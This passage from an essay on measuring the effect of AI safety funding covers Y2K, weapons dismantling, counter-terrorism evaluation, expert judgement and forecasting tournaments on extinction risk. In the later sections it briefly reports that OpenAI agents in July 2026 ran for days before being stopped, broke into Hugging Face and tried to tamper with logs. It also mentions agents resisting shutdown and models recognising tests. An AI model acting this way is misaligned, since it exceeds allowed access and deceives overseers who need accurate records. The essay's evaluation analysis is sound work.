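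Defenders also said that less prepared countries relied less on computers. Chris Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald that the chairman of New Zealand's readiness commission used this argument to reject a comparison with Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam. The argument is good for Vietnam but poor for Italy, which used computers widely. Quiggin added that countries with older machines should have had more trouble, since the fault was mostly in old programs.

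Counting failures was also difficult. The committee noted that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the international coordinating body, although reliable news services had found some in those countries. Companies had no reason to publicise faults they had quickly fixed. But concealment could hide only small failures, and the dispute was about whether there would have been large ones.

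The best evidence about the Y2K fault came from tests. One American state left three computers unrepaired, and they shut down when they reached 1 January 2000. That showed the fault was real, though not that it would have caused a disaster. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2% to 3% of chips built into equipment such as lifts and pumps would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing had cut the prediction to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Anyone deciding whether to replace such equipment could have used that result before the date arrived.

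The sceptics seem to have been mostly right about the scale of the danger. They predicted that poorly prepared countries would be fine, while the Senate committee explained that result only afterwards. But the spending looks more reasonable given what was known in 1998. A country where nobody had repaired anything would also have been a better test than Italy.

### Counting dismantled weapons

The Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which grew out of the bill that Senators Nunn and Lugar introduced in 1991, could count the nuclear warheads that engineers had taken apart. Nobody can steal a dismantled warhead, so each one is a small, permanent reduction in risk. Congress later told the Defense Department to measure the programme's "impact and effectiveness" and asked for an independent review of the metrics that the department proposed in 2010.

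*Improving Metrics for the Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (National Academy of Sciences, 2012) found the programme's proposed measures reasonable for its work gathering and destroying weapons and materials. By then, the programme had expanded into helping other countries build their own capacity to deal with such threats. The review committee called the measures a solid starting point for this newer work but identified shortcomings. It said that anyone designing a measure should first decide what question it will answer and how people will use the answer.

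A count of dismantled warheads can show whether the work is on schedule, but not how much the danger has fallen. A country might have 1,000 warheads at well-guarded bases, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being stolen in a year, and another ten in a neglected depot, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Each group adds about one percentage point to the yearly risk of a theft. Dismantling the ten in the depot would remove a full point and dismantling 900 at the bases only 0.9 points, but a programme rewarded for the number of warheads it dismantles would start with the bases.

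Capacity is harder to measure because it matters only when it is needed. Suppose the programme trains border guards to detect smuggled uranium, and they find none for a year. There may have been no smugglers, or the guards may have missed them all, and counting the guards trained wouldn't show which. The programme could instead send testers across the border with a harmless radioactive source. If the guards caught 8 of 20 testers before the training and 18 of 20 afterwards, their ability would clearly have improved, even if nobody knew how many real smugglers there were.

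AI safety has no good equivalent of the dismantled warhead. A developer can delete a dangerous model, but a stolen copy might survive and another company could train something similar. Funders in this field nearly always pay for capacity, which is the part of the programme the committee found harder to measure.

### Counter-terrorism

Governments spent far more on fighting terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, looked for every evaluation of which measures worked. Among more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, it found only seven that contained even moderately rigorous evaluations of a counter-terrorism programme.

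The review shows that governments were buying these measures with almost no evidence about whether they worked. It doesn't show that researchers tried thousands of times to evaluate them and failed, because most of the 20,000 were probably never meant to evaluate anything. Of the few measures that researchers had evaluated, some didn't achieve their aims and some appeared to increase the likelihood of terrorism. The review is now 20 years old, but its warning about harm is still useful, because nobody will notice that a measure is making things worse if nobody evaluates it.

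American airports began screening all passengers in January 1973, so a researcher can evaluate screening by comparing hijackings before and after. The comparison works because hijackings were common at the time and screening began on a known date. But someone who can't take a gun onto a plane can take hostages elsewhere, so the researcher should also count other kinds of attack. A funder evaluating stricter rules at the largest AI companies has the same problem if those rules lead reckless developers to work somewhere else.

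### Which designs can an AI funder use?

Comparing treated and untreated places requires many places and a treatment that does not spread to the untreated ones. There are only a few leading AI developers. Suppose a funder pays for security teams at three of six developers, chosen at random, and three of the six later suffer a serious breach. If the teams had no effect, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that all three breaches were at the developers without them. Even the most favourable result possible would therefore only just reach the usual 5% significance level. The developers may also copy one another's defences, as organisations that were late to start fixing the Year 2000 bug did.

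Funders can't learn whether laws reduce extinction risk by comparing countries with and without them, because a catastrophe caused by one careless developer would kill people in both. But they can compare protected and unprotected copies of the same AI model, or pay for security at hundreds of smaller companies and count their breaches. These comparisons can show whether a defence works at all, though not how much it reduces existential risk.

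Counting smaller events of the same kind saves a great deal of time. If small accidents are 100 times as common as the disaster, and the programme halves both, it would typically take about 15 years instead of 1,500 to reach a ratio of 10. AI offers plenty of small incidents, and California now requires developers to report the serious ones. What's missing is the knowledge that small and large accidents have the same causes. Foresters learned that putting out every small fire lets dead wood build up for a larger one. Training a model not to make small, visible errors could similarly leave the rare and serious ones in place, and an incident count would then fall while the danger stayed the same. (Nuclear precursor analysis avoids some of this by asking what else would have had to fail.)

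AI offers the best conditions for exercises and simulated attacks. A tester can attack a developer's isolation system thousands of times without waiting for a real attack. After 300 failed attempts, the 3/*n* rule puts the chance of a successful one below 1%. Butler and Finelli calculated that about 16 months of testing could show that a system which handles only one input a day meets an extreme reliability requirement, if each test took a tenth of a second. They objected to testing for systems that are as slow to test as they are to use.

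The 1% limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, so it may not hold for a more capable AI agent or one that recognised that it was being tested. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that ordinary software's reliability in one setting can't be used to predict its reliability in another. A funder should therefore treat the result as out of date once a much more capable model appears.

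Funders can measure capacity for AI too, but it's better to time people doing the job than to count them. The Year 2000 work included rehearsals. The US Navy practised the date change during battle group operations in 1999, and a December exercise exposed problems in the national system for collecting reports of failures while there was still time to correct them. An AI funder could pay for unannounced drills in which an outsider sets off a realistic alert and records how long staff take to shut down the affected system. OpenAI's agents worked together for about 11 days in July 2026 before anyone began stopping them. If staff in a drill now took 20 minutes, that would be evidence of improvement, although it wouldn't show what happens if the agents try to prevent the shutdown.

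### The preparedness paradox

Successful prevention often looks unnecessary afterwards, which is known as the preparedness paradox. If engineers repair every dangerous Y2K fault before 2000, nothing happens, and people conclude there was nothing to repair. Voters and donors may then refuse to pay for the next repair. Robin Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, compared the spending to fire insurance, which nobody considers wasted just because the house didn't burn down. He thought companies that had skipped the work were lucky.

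Luck could plausibly explain why one unprepared company avoided a serious failure, but it is a poor explanation for why thousands did. If each unprepared company had a 10% chance of a serious failure, about 100 out of 1,000 should have had one.

The opposite mistake is to take credit for every quiet year. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Declares Y2K Rollover a Success* (2000) reports that American officials were calling the rollover "a major managerial accomplishment" within two days of the date change. Quiggin had noticed that officials who recommended expensive repairs could always say the repairs had worked, whether or not they had, while those who recommended waiting would be blamed for any failure. AI safety grantmakers have a similar incentive, since they will get little thanks for ending a useless programme but will have to explain themselves if they end one shortly before an accident.

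A quiet year in a place that prepared well can't settle the argument, because both sides can explain it. The hypothetical numbers below compare such a year with observations that could settle it.

| Observation | Chance if the danger was serious | Chance if people exaggerated it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens where people prepared thoroughly | 95% | 99% | 1.04 in favour of exaggeration |
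| Nothing happens in a similar place that did little | 40% | 97% | 2.4 in favour of exaggeration |
| Repair teams find almost no faults that could have stopped a critical system | 10% | 80% | 8 in favour of exaggeration |
| An unrepaired critical system fails badly in a test | 60% | 5% | 12 in favour of serious danger |

A funder needs to know whether its programme averted the danger. For AI, it could run copies of a model in a sealed simulation, some with the protection it paid for and some without. If only the unprotected copies do serious harm, and similar models are safe in ordinary use, the protection is probably part of the reason. If neither group does harm, the funder can't claim that its programme prevented any. If both do, the protection failed the test, and any safety in ordinary use is due to something else or to luck.

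The funder should write down these interpretations before the simulation. It could also pay someone to argue against the programme. Quiggin suggests giving sceptics an official role, like the "devil's advocate" who collected evidence against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. He complains that Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars on the Year 2000 problem and then published a 17-page report on the results that did not try to compare costs and benefits.

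## Using expert judgement when no forecast can be scored

Even after drills and simulated attacks, someone still has to guess some numbers, such as the chance that a flaw missed by auditors leads to extinction. Funders usually ask experts for these numbers, but nobody will ever be able to score the answers, so funders need another way to decide whose judgement to trust and how much.

### When experience produces skill

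*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) argues that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the situation contains reliable cues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree but settled on the same two conditions.

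Nurses caring for newborns met both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task is impossible.

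Extinction risk meets neither condition. Nobody knows which cues are reliable, and a grantmaker with ten years' experience has had no feedback on whether any grant lowered the risk. Confidence is not good evidence of accuracy, because people feel sure when their evidence fits together, even if it is weak and repetitive. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell how each would do. He went on feeling certain even after the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless. A grantmaker interviewing the founder of a new AI safety group can easily feel the same certainty, but will have no results to check it against.

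Feedback can be worse than none when experts' own actions make their predictions come true. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them and made his hunches come true. Similarly, a well-known funder's grant can help a group hire good people and attract other donors. When the group grows, the funder may conclude that it is good at picking groups.

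Grantmakers may still be skilled at parts of their job. Kahneman and Klein point out that auditors can be good at checking accounts but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A grantmaker who has followed 100 researchers for several years may well be able to tell which of them will finish a project, because they find out within a year or two whether they were right. But the same grantmaker can only make an informed guess about how much the project reduces extinction risk.

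### Asking forecasters to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring is meant to reward careful work on questions that nobody can settle. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two teams that don't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and their prize shrinks with the square of the difference between their prediction and the actual median. Organisers can work out the prizes as soon as the forecasts are in.

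The method relies on people expecting one another to be careful. Suppose three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if they all give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Any of these is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious work, the other two can win only by doing it as well. (This assumes that everyone who works hard expects the others who do so to reach the same answer.)

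Karger and his co-authors also give a more general model. Let θ be the true answer, *f* a person's forecast and *f̄* the average of everyone's forecasts. The person wants to minimise

α(*f* − θ)² + π(*f* − *f̄*)² + *C*(*e*)

where α is how much she cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize and *C*(*e*) is the cost of her effort. Once she has done her research, her best forecast is

*f* = (α × her estimate of θ + π × her estimate of *f̄*) / (α + π)

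If a forecaster thinks the others are unbiased, her own estimate is the same as the one she expects from them, and she should report what she believes. But suppose she puts the risk of some catastrophe at 5% and expects everyone else to say 1%. If a prize for matching the others matters to her three times as much as the truth, she should report (5% + 3 × 1%) / 4 = 2%, which hides most of her disagreement.

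Rewarding teams for agreeing with each other does not penalize a bias they share. If both teams have read the same mistaken paper, they will agree and win their prizes anyway. The proposed safeguard is to recruit people with strong forecasting records, since nobody will expect them to be biased. This is reasonable for questions like next month's oil price, on which forecasters can build a record, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions.

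The other weaknesses are easier to reduce. Someone who knows an obscure fact might leave it out of their forecast because they expect the other team not to know it. But if each of 50 people on that team has a 10% chance of finding the fact and would tell the rest, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Organisers can keep team membership secret to prevent friends from coordinating, and have judges read people's reasons to discourage laziness.

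### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021 the researchers tested the method on ten questions whose answers would be known within four weeks, such as COVID-19 cases in India and the temperature in New York. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups and offered each group five prizes of $100. They also recruited 17 superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the table, zero is the unscored group's average error, and lower numbers are better.

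| Group | People | Who won the prizes | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscored | 433 | Winners of a random draw | −0.34 |
| Ordinary scoring | 423 | Those closest to what happened | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Those closest to the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | Those closest to what happened | −0.87 |

People under reciprocal scoring did about as well as those under ordinary scoring, and both groups did better than the unscored group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse. The experiment shows that predicting a panel's answers can make people work harder. But the superforecasters were good at these questions, so people who predicted their answers well also came close to the truth. Nobody knows whether superforecasters' answers about extinction would be as close to the truth.

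The second study asked questions that nobody could settle. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 policies would save from COVID-19. They worked alone for the first four days, then with their team for the rest of the two weeks. The teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Both ranked a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order highly, and the pooled forecast was more than 40,000 lives saved that year.

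Later research partly supports the ranking. It also found that banning large gatherings did relatively little, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. The orders they assessed were stricter than most real ones. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of the 19 respondents admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

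The forecasters also predicted total U.S. deaths from COVID-19, which can be checked against reported deaths. Their median for 2020 was about 280,000, and the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. The ranking of policies could still be right even though the totals were too low. But the totals were too low even though two teams agreed about COVID-19 and the disease had already been spreading for months, so funders should be cautious about relying on agreement between two teams about extinction.

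Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call scores of this kind a silver standard. They say organisers should treat these scores warily and trust them only where they reduce noise or bias, or help predict something that people can check.

### The extinction tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock co-founded, tried reciprocal scoring on forecasts of extinction. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly experts on particular risks. They made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams, and FRI gave prizes for good explanations. For questions about dates after 2030, FRI scored participants on how well they predicted the forecasts of both groups.

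Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with FRI, gives these medians. Extinction here includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

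The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion didn't materially change either group's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because nobody would soon prove them wrong. Those most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

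People with the highest reciprocal scores thought extinction less likely. Among the top fifth of each group, the median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. This gives funders only a weak reason to believe the lower numbers, because that top fifth included just five experts. Superforecasters were also no better than experts at predicting experts' forecasts, and did better only at predicting those of other superforecasters. They are a fairly small social group and have often discussed forecasts with one another, so, as Hadshar says, they may simply know what their friends think.

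*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, by FRI, reports that 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, on subjects including AI benchmarks, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall on the shorter-term questions. Their records therefore give a funder no reason to prefer one group's long-term estimate to the other's, although the estimates, 0.38% and 3%, differ eightfold.

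FRI now runs a continuing panel of AI experts, partly to find out whose forecasts deserve trust. The institute's head says that most forecasters have so far substantially underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, but raised it to 1% on the assumption that AI could cheaply replace human labour by 2070. Experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Someone who has underestimated AI progress may therefore have set their overall estimate of extinction risk too low, even by their own reasoning.

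### What the disagreement means for a grant

In another project, FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to look for questions, resolving by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

Suppose someone who accepts the tournament experts' 3% estimate puts the hypothetical audit grant's price at $200 million per percentage point. If the grant removes the same share of the total risk whatever that total is, the other groups should use very different prices.

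| Group | Risk from AI by 2100 | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| FRI's concerned participants | 20% | $30 million |
| Tournament experts | 3% | $200 million |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.38% | $1.6 billion |
| FRI's sceptical participants | 0.12% | $5 billion |

Experts' disagreements about the probability of extinction from AI matter greatly to a donor choosing between AI and malaria. They matter much less to a donor choosing between two AI grants, because a higher or lower probability usually changes the cost-effectiveness of both grants together. The exception is when the reason for the disagreement affects one grant more than the other. Some tournament participants thought extinction unlikely because governments would regulate AI well, which would make a campaign for audits less necessary. Others thought it unlikely because an AI would struggle to kill people in remote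 places, which doesn't help a donor choose between audits and better isolation.

The tournament's participants agreed more about how to divide resources than about probabilities. FRI asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI only when FRI asked them, after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending money on these risks.

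### Putting prices on researchers and policies

Grantmakers can also compare grants directly, without estimating the risk of extinction. A blogger asked readers who had worked on AI alignment, especially as grantmakers, how much they valued various goods relative to one extra graduate of a training programme like MATS. He received 61 responses and excluded 11, most of them because the respondent had failed a comprehension question. The median respondent valued $1 million given to a good grantmaker as highly as eight graduates, or $125,000 per graduate.

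Respondents to one survey seemed almost indifferent between improving US AI policy by 5% and gaining 13 technical academics. The survey defined the 5% as moving the expected policy from the 50th to the 55th percentile of what the respondent thought possible. Someone who saw little difference between those percentiles could reasonably give the improvement a low value, even while believing that government matters enormously. One reader said that, even with this definition, he would probably rather have 32.5 good video makers than the policy improvement. Answers varied widely, and the blogger advised using the median only as a very rough starting point.

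The unit was also unclear. One reader guessed that researchers who fit the survey's description of "exceptional" might differ in impact by a factor of 10,000 or more. Another pointed out that adding one person to a MATS class costs only about $20,000 to $25,000. That makes the programme look like a bargain at $125,000 per graduate. But the extra person may be weaker than a typical graduate, and most participants have already spent many hours studying at someone else's expense before they arrive.

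Asking for ratios lets a funder check whether each person is consistent. Suppose a grantmaker says that a training grant is worth five times as much as an audit campaign, and that the audit campaign is worth four times as much as a series of videos. The training grant should then be worth 20 times as much as the videos. If the grantmaker says 10 when asked directly, their own answers differ by a factor of two, so a twofold difference between two such people may not be a real disagreement.

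### The argument over written criteria

Most grant decisions involve no survey. The critic who complained that the five largest AI safety funders use no written criteria for most governance applications used to run an AI policy group that all five had turned down, so he has a grievance. He also has relevant experience, because he spent five years helping to run public competitions for homelessness funding. Applicants could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as they had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored anything that was hard to count, and everyone could see the results.

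His claim is a little too strong. Open Philanthropy did publish criteria for AI governance grants, including an applicant's theory of change, track record and judgement. But it weighed them "holistically", and its letter rejecting his group included no scores. Longview Philanthropy says it attaches numerical predictions to the grants it recommends. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average score passed a threshold, which was 2.9 at one point, but they had no shared list of criteria for a high score.

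One of the fund's managers replied that this fund deliberately chose people with different principles, and he doubted that any well-functioning fund had formal criteria. The critic answered with examples of foundations that publish scoring sheets. Another manager had once suggested measuring grants in "micro-dooms", each a one in a million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. By this measure, the audit grant would achieve 100 micro-dooms at $20,000 each. He later decided that such estimates were too difficult to get right, and that grantmakers mostly have to rely on their best guesses. A third grantmaker worried that groups would try to maximize their scores, for example by holding hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff.

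Some psychological evidence supports critics of expert judgement. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians whose judgements they were based on, because people often judge the same case differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same result for the same case.

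A scoring sheet could make grantmakers more consistent in the same way. But the clinicians' tests contained information about the patients, and the homelessness judges could count apartments. If the items on an AI safety funder's sheet have nothing to do with extinction risk, the funder will make the same mistake every time. Written criteria are still useful because other people can read them and object. The worry about gaming is a reason to let grantmakers overrule the total, provided they write down why.

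An average can also hide the most useful information. If three managers score one application 3, 3 and 3, and another 5, 5 and −1, both average 3 and pass the 2.9 threshold. But one manager thinks the second grant would do harm, and the funder should find out why before paying.

### A procedure for five raters

Suppose five people assess the audit grant. Each works alone and writes down a probability for every link in the chain, with the main reason for it. They shouldn't see the campaign's numbers or one another's, because the first number people hear tends to pull their estimates towards it. The funder then compares the lowest and highest answers. The figures below are hypothetical.

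| Link | Lowest | Highest | Ratio | What could narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grant's effect on the bill's chances | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3 | A count of undecided legislators |
| The audits are competent | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 | A trial audit |
| They catch a flaw everyone else missed | 0.05 | 0.4 | 8 | Planted flaws |
| The developer fixes it | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 | The developer's past behaviour |
| The flaw would have caused a catastrophe | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 1,000 | Very little |

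The raters would do better to discuss the third link, where they still disagree widely and a test could help. They will want to argue about the last link, where they disagree most, but after the tournament's four months of discussion, a funder should expect little from another afternoon. After the discussion, the raters write down new estimates, and the funder keeps both the old and new sets. If the estimates haven't changed, the funder should plan with the whole range instead of pushing the raters to agree.

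Each rater should also predict the median of the other raters' scores. The funder can use this prediction to check whether the rater understands the others' reasons, without treating it as a test of accuracy. A rater whose prediction is far off probably hasn't understood them, as may have happened to the tournament participants who overestimated other people's concern about AI. Occasionally, the funder can also have raters rescore an old application with the names changed. If a rater's new score is far from the old one, small differences between that rater's scores for different applications mean very little.

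Some raters should come from outside the field. In 2025 the critic looked up the AI safety staff at the five largest funders and found nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism, the movement to do good as efficiently as possible. People who read the same arguments tend to make the same mistakes. If each pair of raters' errors has a correlation of ρ, then *n* equally accurate raters are worth only

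*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten insiders are worth 1.8 independent raters, and even the 107 people who answered Rethink Priorities' survey would be worth just under two.

Adding ten more insiders to the first ten would reduce the variance of the group's error by less than 5%. Adding one outsider who is as accurate as an insider, but whose errors are uncorrelated with theirs, would reduce it by 35% if the funder weighted the answers correctly. Even an outsider with four times an insider's error variance would reduce it by 12%. An experienced lobbyist who has never thought about extinction could therefore improve the estimate of the bill's chances more than another ten AI safety researchers would.

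## Forecasting how an intervention changes the chance of catastrophe

A funder can't learn what a particular intervention would change just by choosing better raters. Funders can also ask for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume some other event happens. For example, a funder might ask for the risk of extinction if a country passes an audit law and the risk if it doesn't. Conditional forecasts have other uses, but treating the difference between these two risks as the effect of the law is usually a mistake.

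### The averaging rule

A person's conditional forecasts have to average to her unconditional one. If *U* is extinction from AI and *c* is some earlier event, then

P(*U*) = P(*c*) × P(*U* if *c*) + P(not *c*) × P(*U* if not *c*)

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 3% and thinks a certain kind of AI accident has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If the accident would raise her estimate to 7%, then reaching 2030 without one must lower her estimate to 2%, because 0.2 × 7% + 0.8 × 2% = 3%. If both outcomes would raise her estimate, her present estimate is too low.

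The rule also limits how much an event can raise the risk. If the overall risk is 3%, an event with a 20% chance can raise it to at most 15%, or five times as much, because 0.2 × 15% already makes up the whole 3%.

Separate forecasts easily break the rule. On Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, people bet play money on whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. By May 2026 only two people had traded. Their prices implied a 13% risk if revenue from deep learning (the technique behind current AI) doubles every two years until 2030, and 5% if it doesn't, so the overall risk had to be between 5% and 13%. The prices also implied a 45% risk if developers shut down an AI system for seeking power before 2050, and 13% if they don't, which puts the overall risk between 13% and 45%. Only 13% fits both ranges, and the overall risk could be 13% only if revenue were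 certain to double at that rate and a shutdown were impossible.

### Finding events worth forecasting

A funder also needs to know which events to ask about. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find them. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for the probability that AI will cause extinction by 2100. They then asked for an event that was at least 10% likely to happen by about 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. They repeated this for later dates and drew the answers as a tree leading from the near future to extinction.

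Staff turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick forecasts to help choose a shortlist, and the same eight then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven experts who were more worried about AI answered random selections from the shortlist.

The researchers measured how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction each answer should remove. The uncertainty in a probability *p* is

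H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln (1 − *p*)

which is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and highest at 50%. The share of uncertainty that a question removes, on average, is

1 − [P(*c*) × H(P(*U* if *c*)) + P(not *c*) × H(P(*U* if not *c*))] / H(P(*U*))

Learning whether the event happens would remove about 4% of the uncertainty for the forecaster who would move from 3% to either 7% or 2%. It would remove only 0.8% if the event would raise her estimate to 50% but had a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The measure therefore gives higher scores to events that are both likely enough to matter and closely connected to extinction.

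McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For later questions the advantage was elevenfold, but it could have been chance (p = 0.10). These were the superforecasters' top five:

| Event | By | Average chance | Average multiple of the extinction risk if it happens | Uncertainty removed |
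|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people, without anyone intending it, and the world's response hardly lowers the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6% | 23 | 6.3% |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, votes, travel, internet access, housing or jobs | 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.7% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.6% |
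| Experts agree that a pathogen able to threaten human extinction is possible and could be made cheaply | 2030 | 39% | 1.9 | 1.4% |

The best platform question, on whether OpenAI will announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligent AI, removed only 0.28%. But platforms mostly attract people to questions that are interesting in themselves, so the ninefold advantage is over questions that nobody designed for this purpose.

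The two averages in the second row combine very different forecasts, so together they seem to break the averaging rule, under which an event with a 16% chance can't multiply the risk by 13. One forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the extinction risk from 0.1% to 10%. The question removed 25% of that person's uncertainty, and without them the average reduction would fall from 3.6% to about 0.5%. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

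The study has other weaknesses. Its quick first round probably discarded some good questions. The experts' second most informative question for 2030, about AI systems that buy things on their own, entered the shortlist through a random draw from the bottom half. The superforecasters' average estimate of the extinction risk was 0.25% in the main survey but 0.94% in a follow-up months later, mostly because two people raised theirs about fourfold. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that there is little evidence on whether people can make accurate conditional forecasts, and most studies of forecasting accuracy cover no more than two years.

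Still, even the best questions removed little of the uncertainty. The experts also found the later questions far more informative than those for 2030, at 5.9% against 0.63%. The question they rated highest, whether anyone will have built an aligned AI with broadly human-level abilities by 2070, removed almost 15%, but a funder making grants in 2026 can't wait for the answer.

### Questions that may already have answers

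In October 2024, the 12 people forecasting on Metaculus' power-seeking question, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, put the chance at 70%. To qualify, the system must have cost at least $5 million, and hacking on its own initiative counts as seeking power. The question may already have been settled in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI stopped the runs, though a strict judge could argue that stopping a run doesn't disable the model.

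A lower-ranked question is whether, by 2030, an official inquiry or a leading AI company will report that one of the company's systems acted deceptively. One version of the criteria requires only that the system "may have" deceived its developers. Some of the July agents tried to tamper with logs, so this question is at least close to resolving yes.

The other questions have not yet resolved. No AI accident has killed a million people. The revenue question can't resolve as a yes before 2030, but a single two-year period of slow growth would resolve it as a no.

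McCaslin and colleagues suggest returning to the forecasters as the questions resolve, starting in 2030, to see whether their estimates of extinction risk have changed as they predicted. If the event in the power-seeking question has already happened, someone could do this now. The eight superforecasters said that such an event would multiply their estimates by 2.4 on average. If their estimates have barely changed, funders should give less weight to what people say would change their minds.

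### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

Suppose a government wants to know whether compulsory masks would save lives in a pandemic. The usual method, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, is to open two prediction markets, one on deaths if masks become compulsory and one on deaths if they don't. Karger and colleagues use this case to explain why they wanted a better method. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so forecasters could expect more deaths with compulsory masks than without them, even if masks save lives.

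A hypothetical AI treaty shows how large the error can be. In this example, there is a 30% chance that AI is highly dangerous. Without a treaty, the risk of extinction is 12% if AI is highly dangerous and 2% if it isn't. The treaty would cut the risk by a quarter in both cases. But governments sign it in 50% of the high-danger cases, because they are frightened, and in only 5% of the others.

| Case | Probability | Risk of extinction |
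|---|---|---|
| High danger, treaty | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 9% |
| Low danger, treaty | 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 | 1.5% |
| High danger, no treaty | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 12% |
| Low danger, no treaty | 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 | 2% |

A perfectly informed forecaster would then give

risk if governments sign = (0.15 × 9% + 0.035 × 1.5%) / 0.185 ≈ 7.6%

risk if they don't = (0.15 × 12% + 0.665 × 2%) / 0.815 ≈ 3.8%

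The treaty lowers the risk, even though it seems to double it in the conditional forecasts. If governments always signed it, the risk would be 0.3 × 9% + 0.7 × 1.5% = 3.75%, and if they never did, it would be 5%. News that they had signed it would still be a good reason to worry more, because it would mean that AI was probably dangerous. The treaty would have to cut the risk by more than 62% before the conditional forecast was lower with it than without it.

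Checking the forecasts with the averaging rule doesn't reveal this mistake, because 0.185 × 7.6% + 0.815 × 3.8% gives the correct overall risk of about 4.5%. Both conditional forecasts are accurate, but they don't measure what the funder wants to know.

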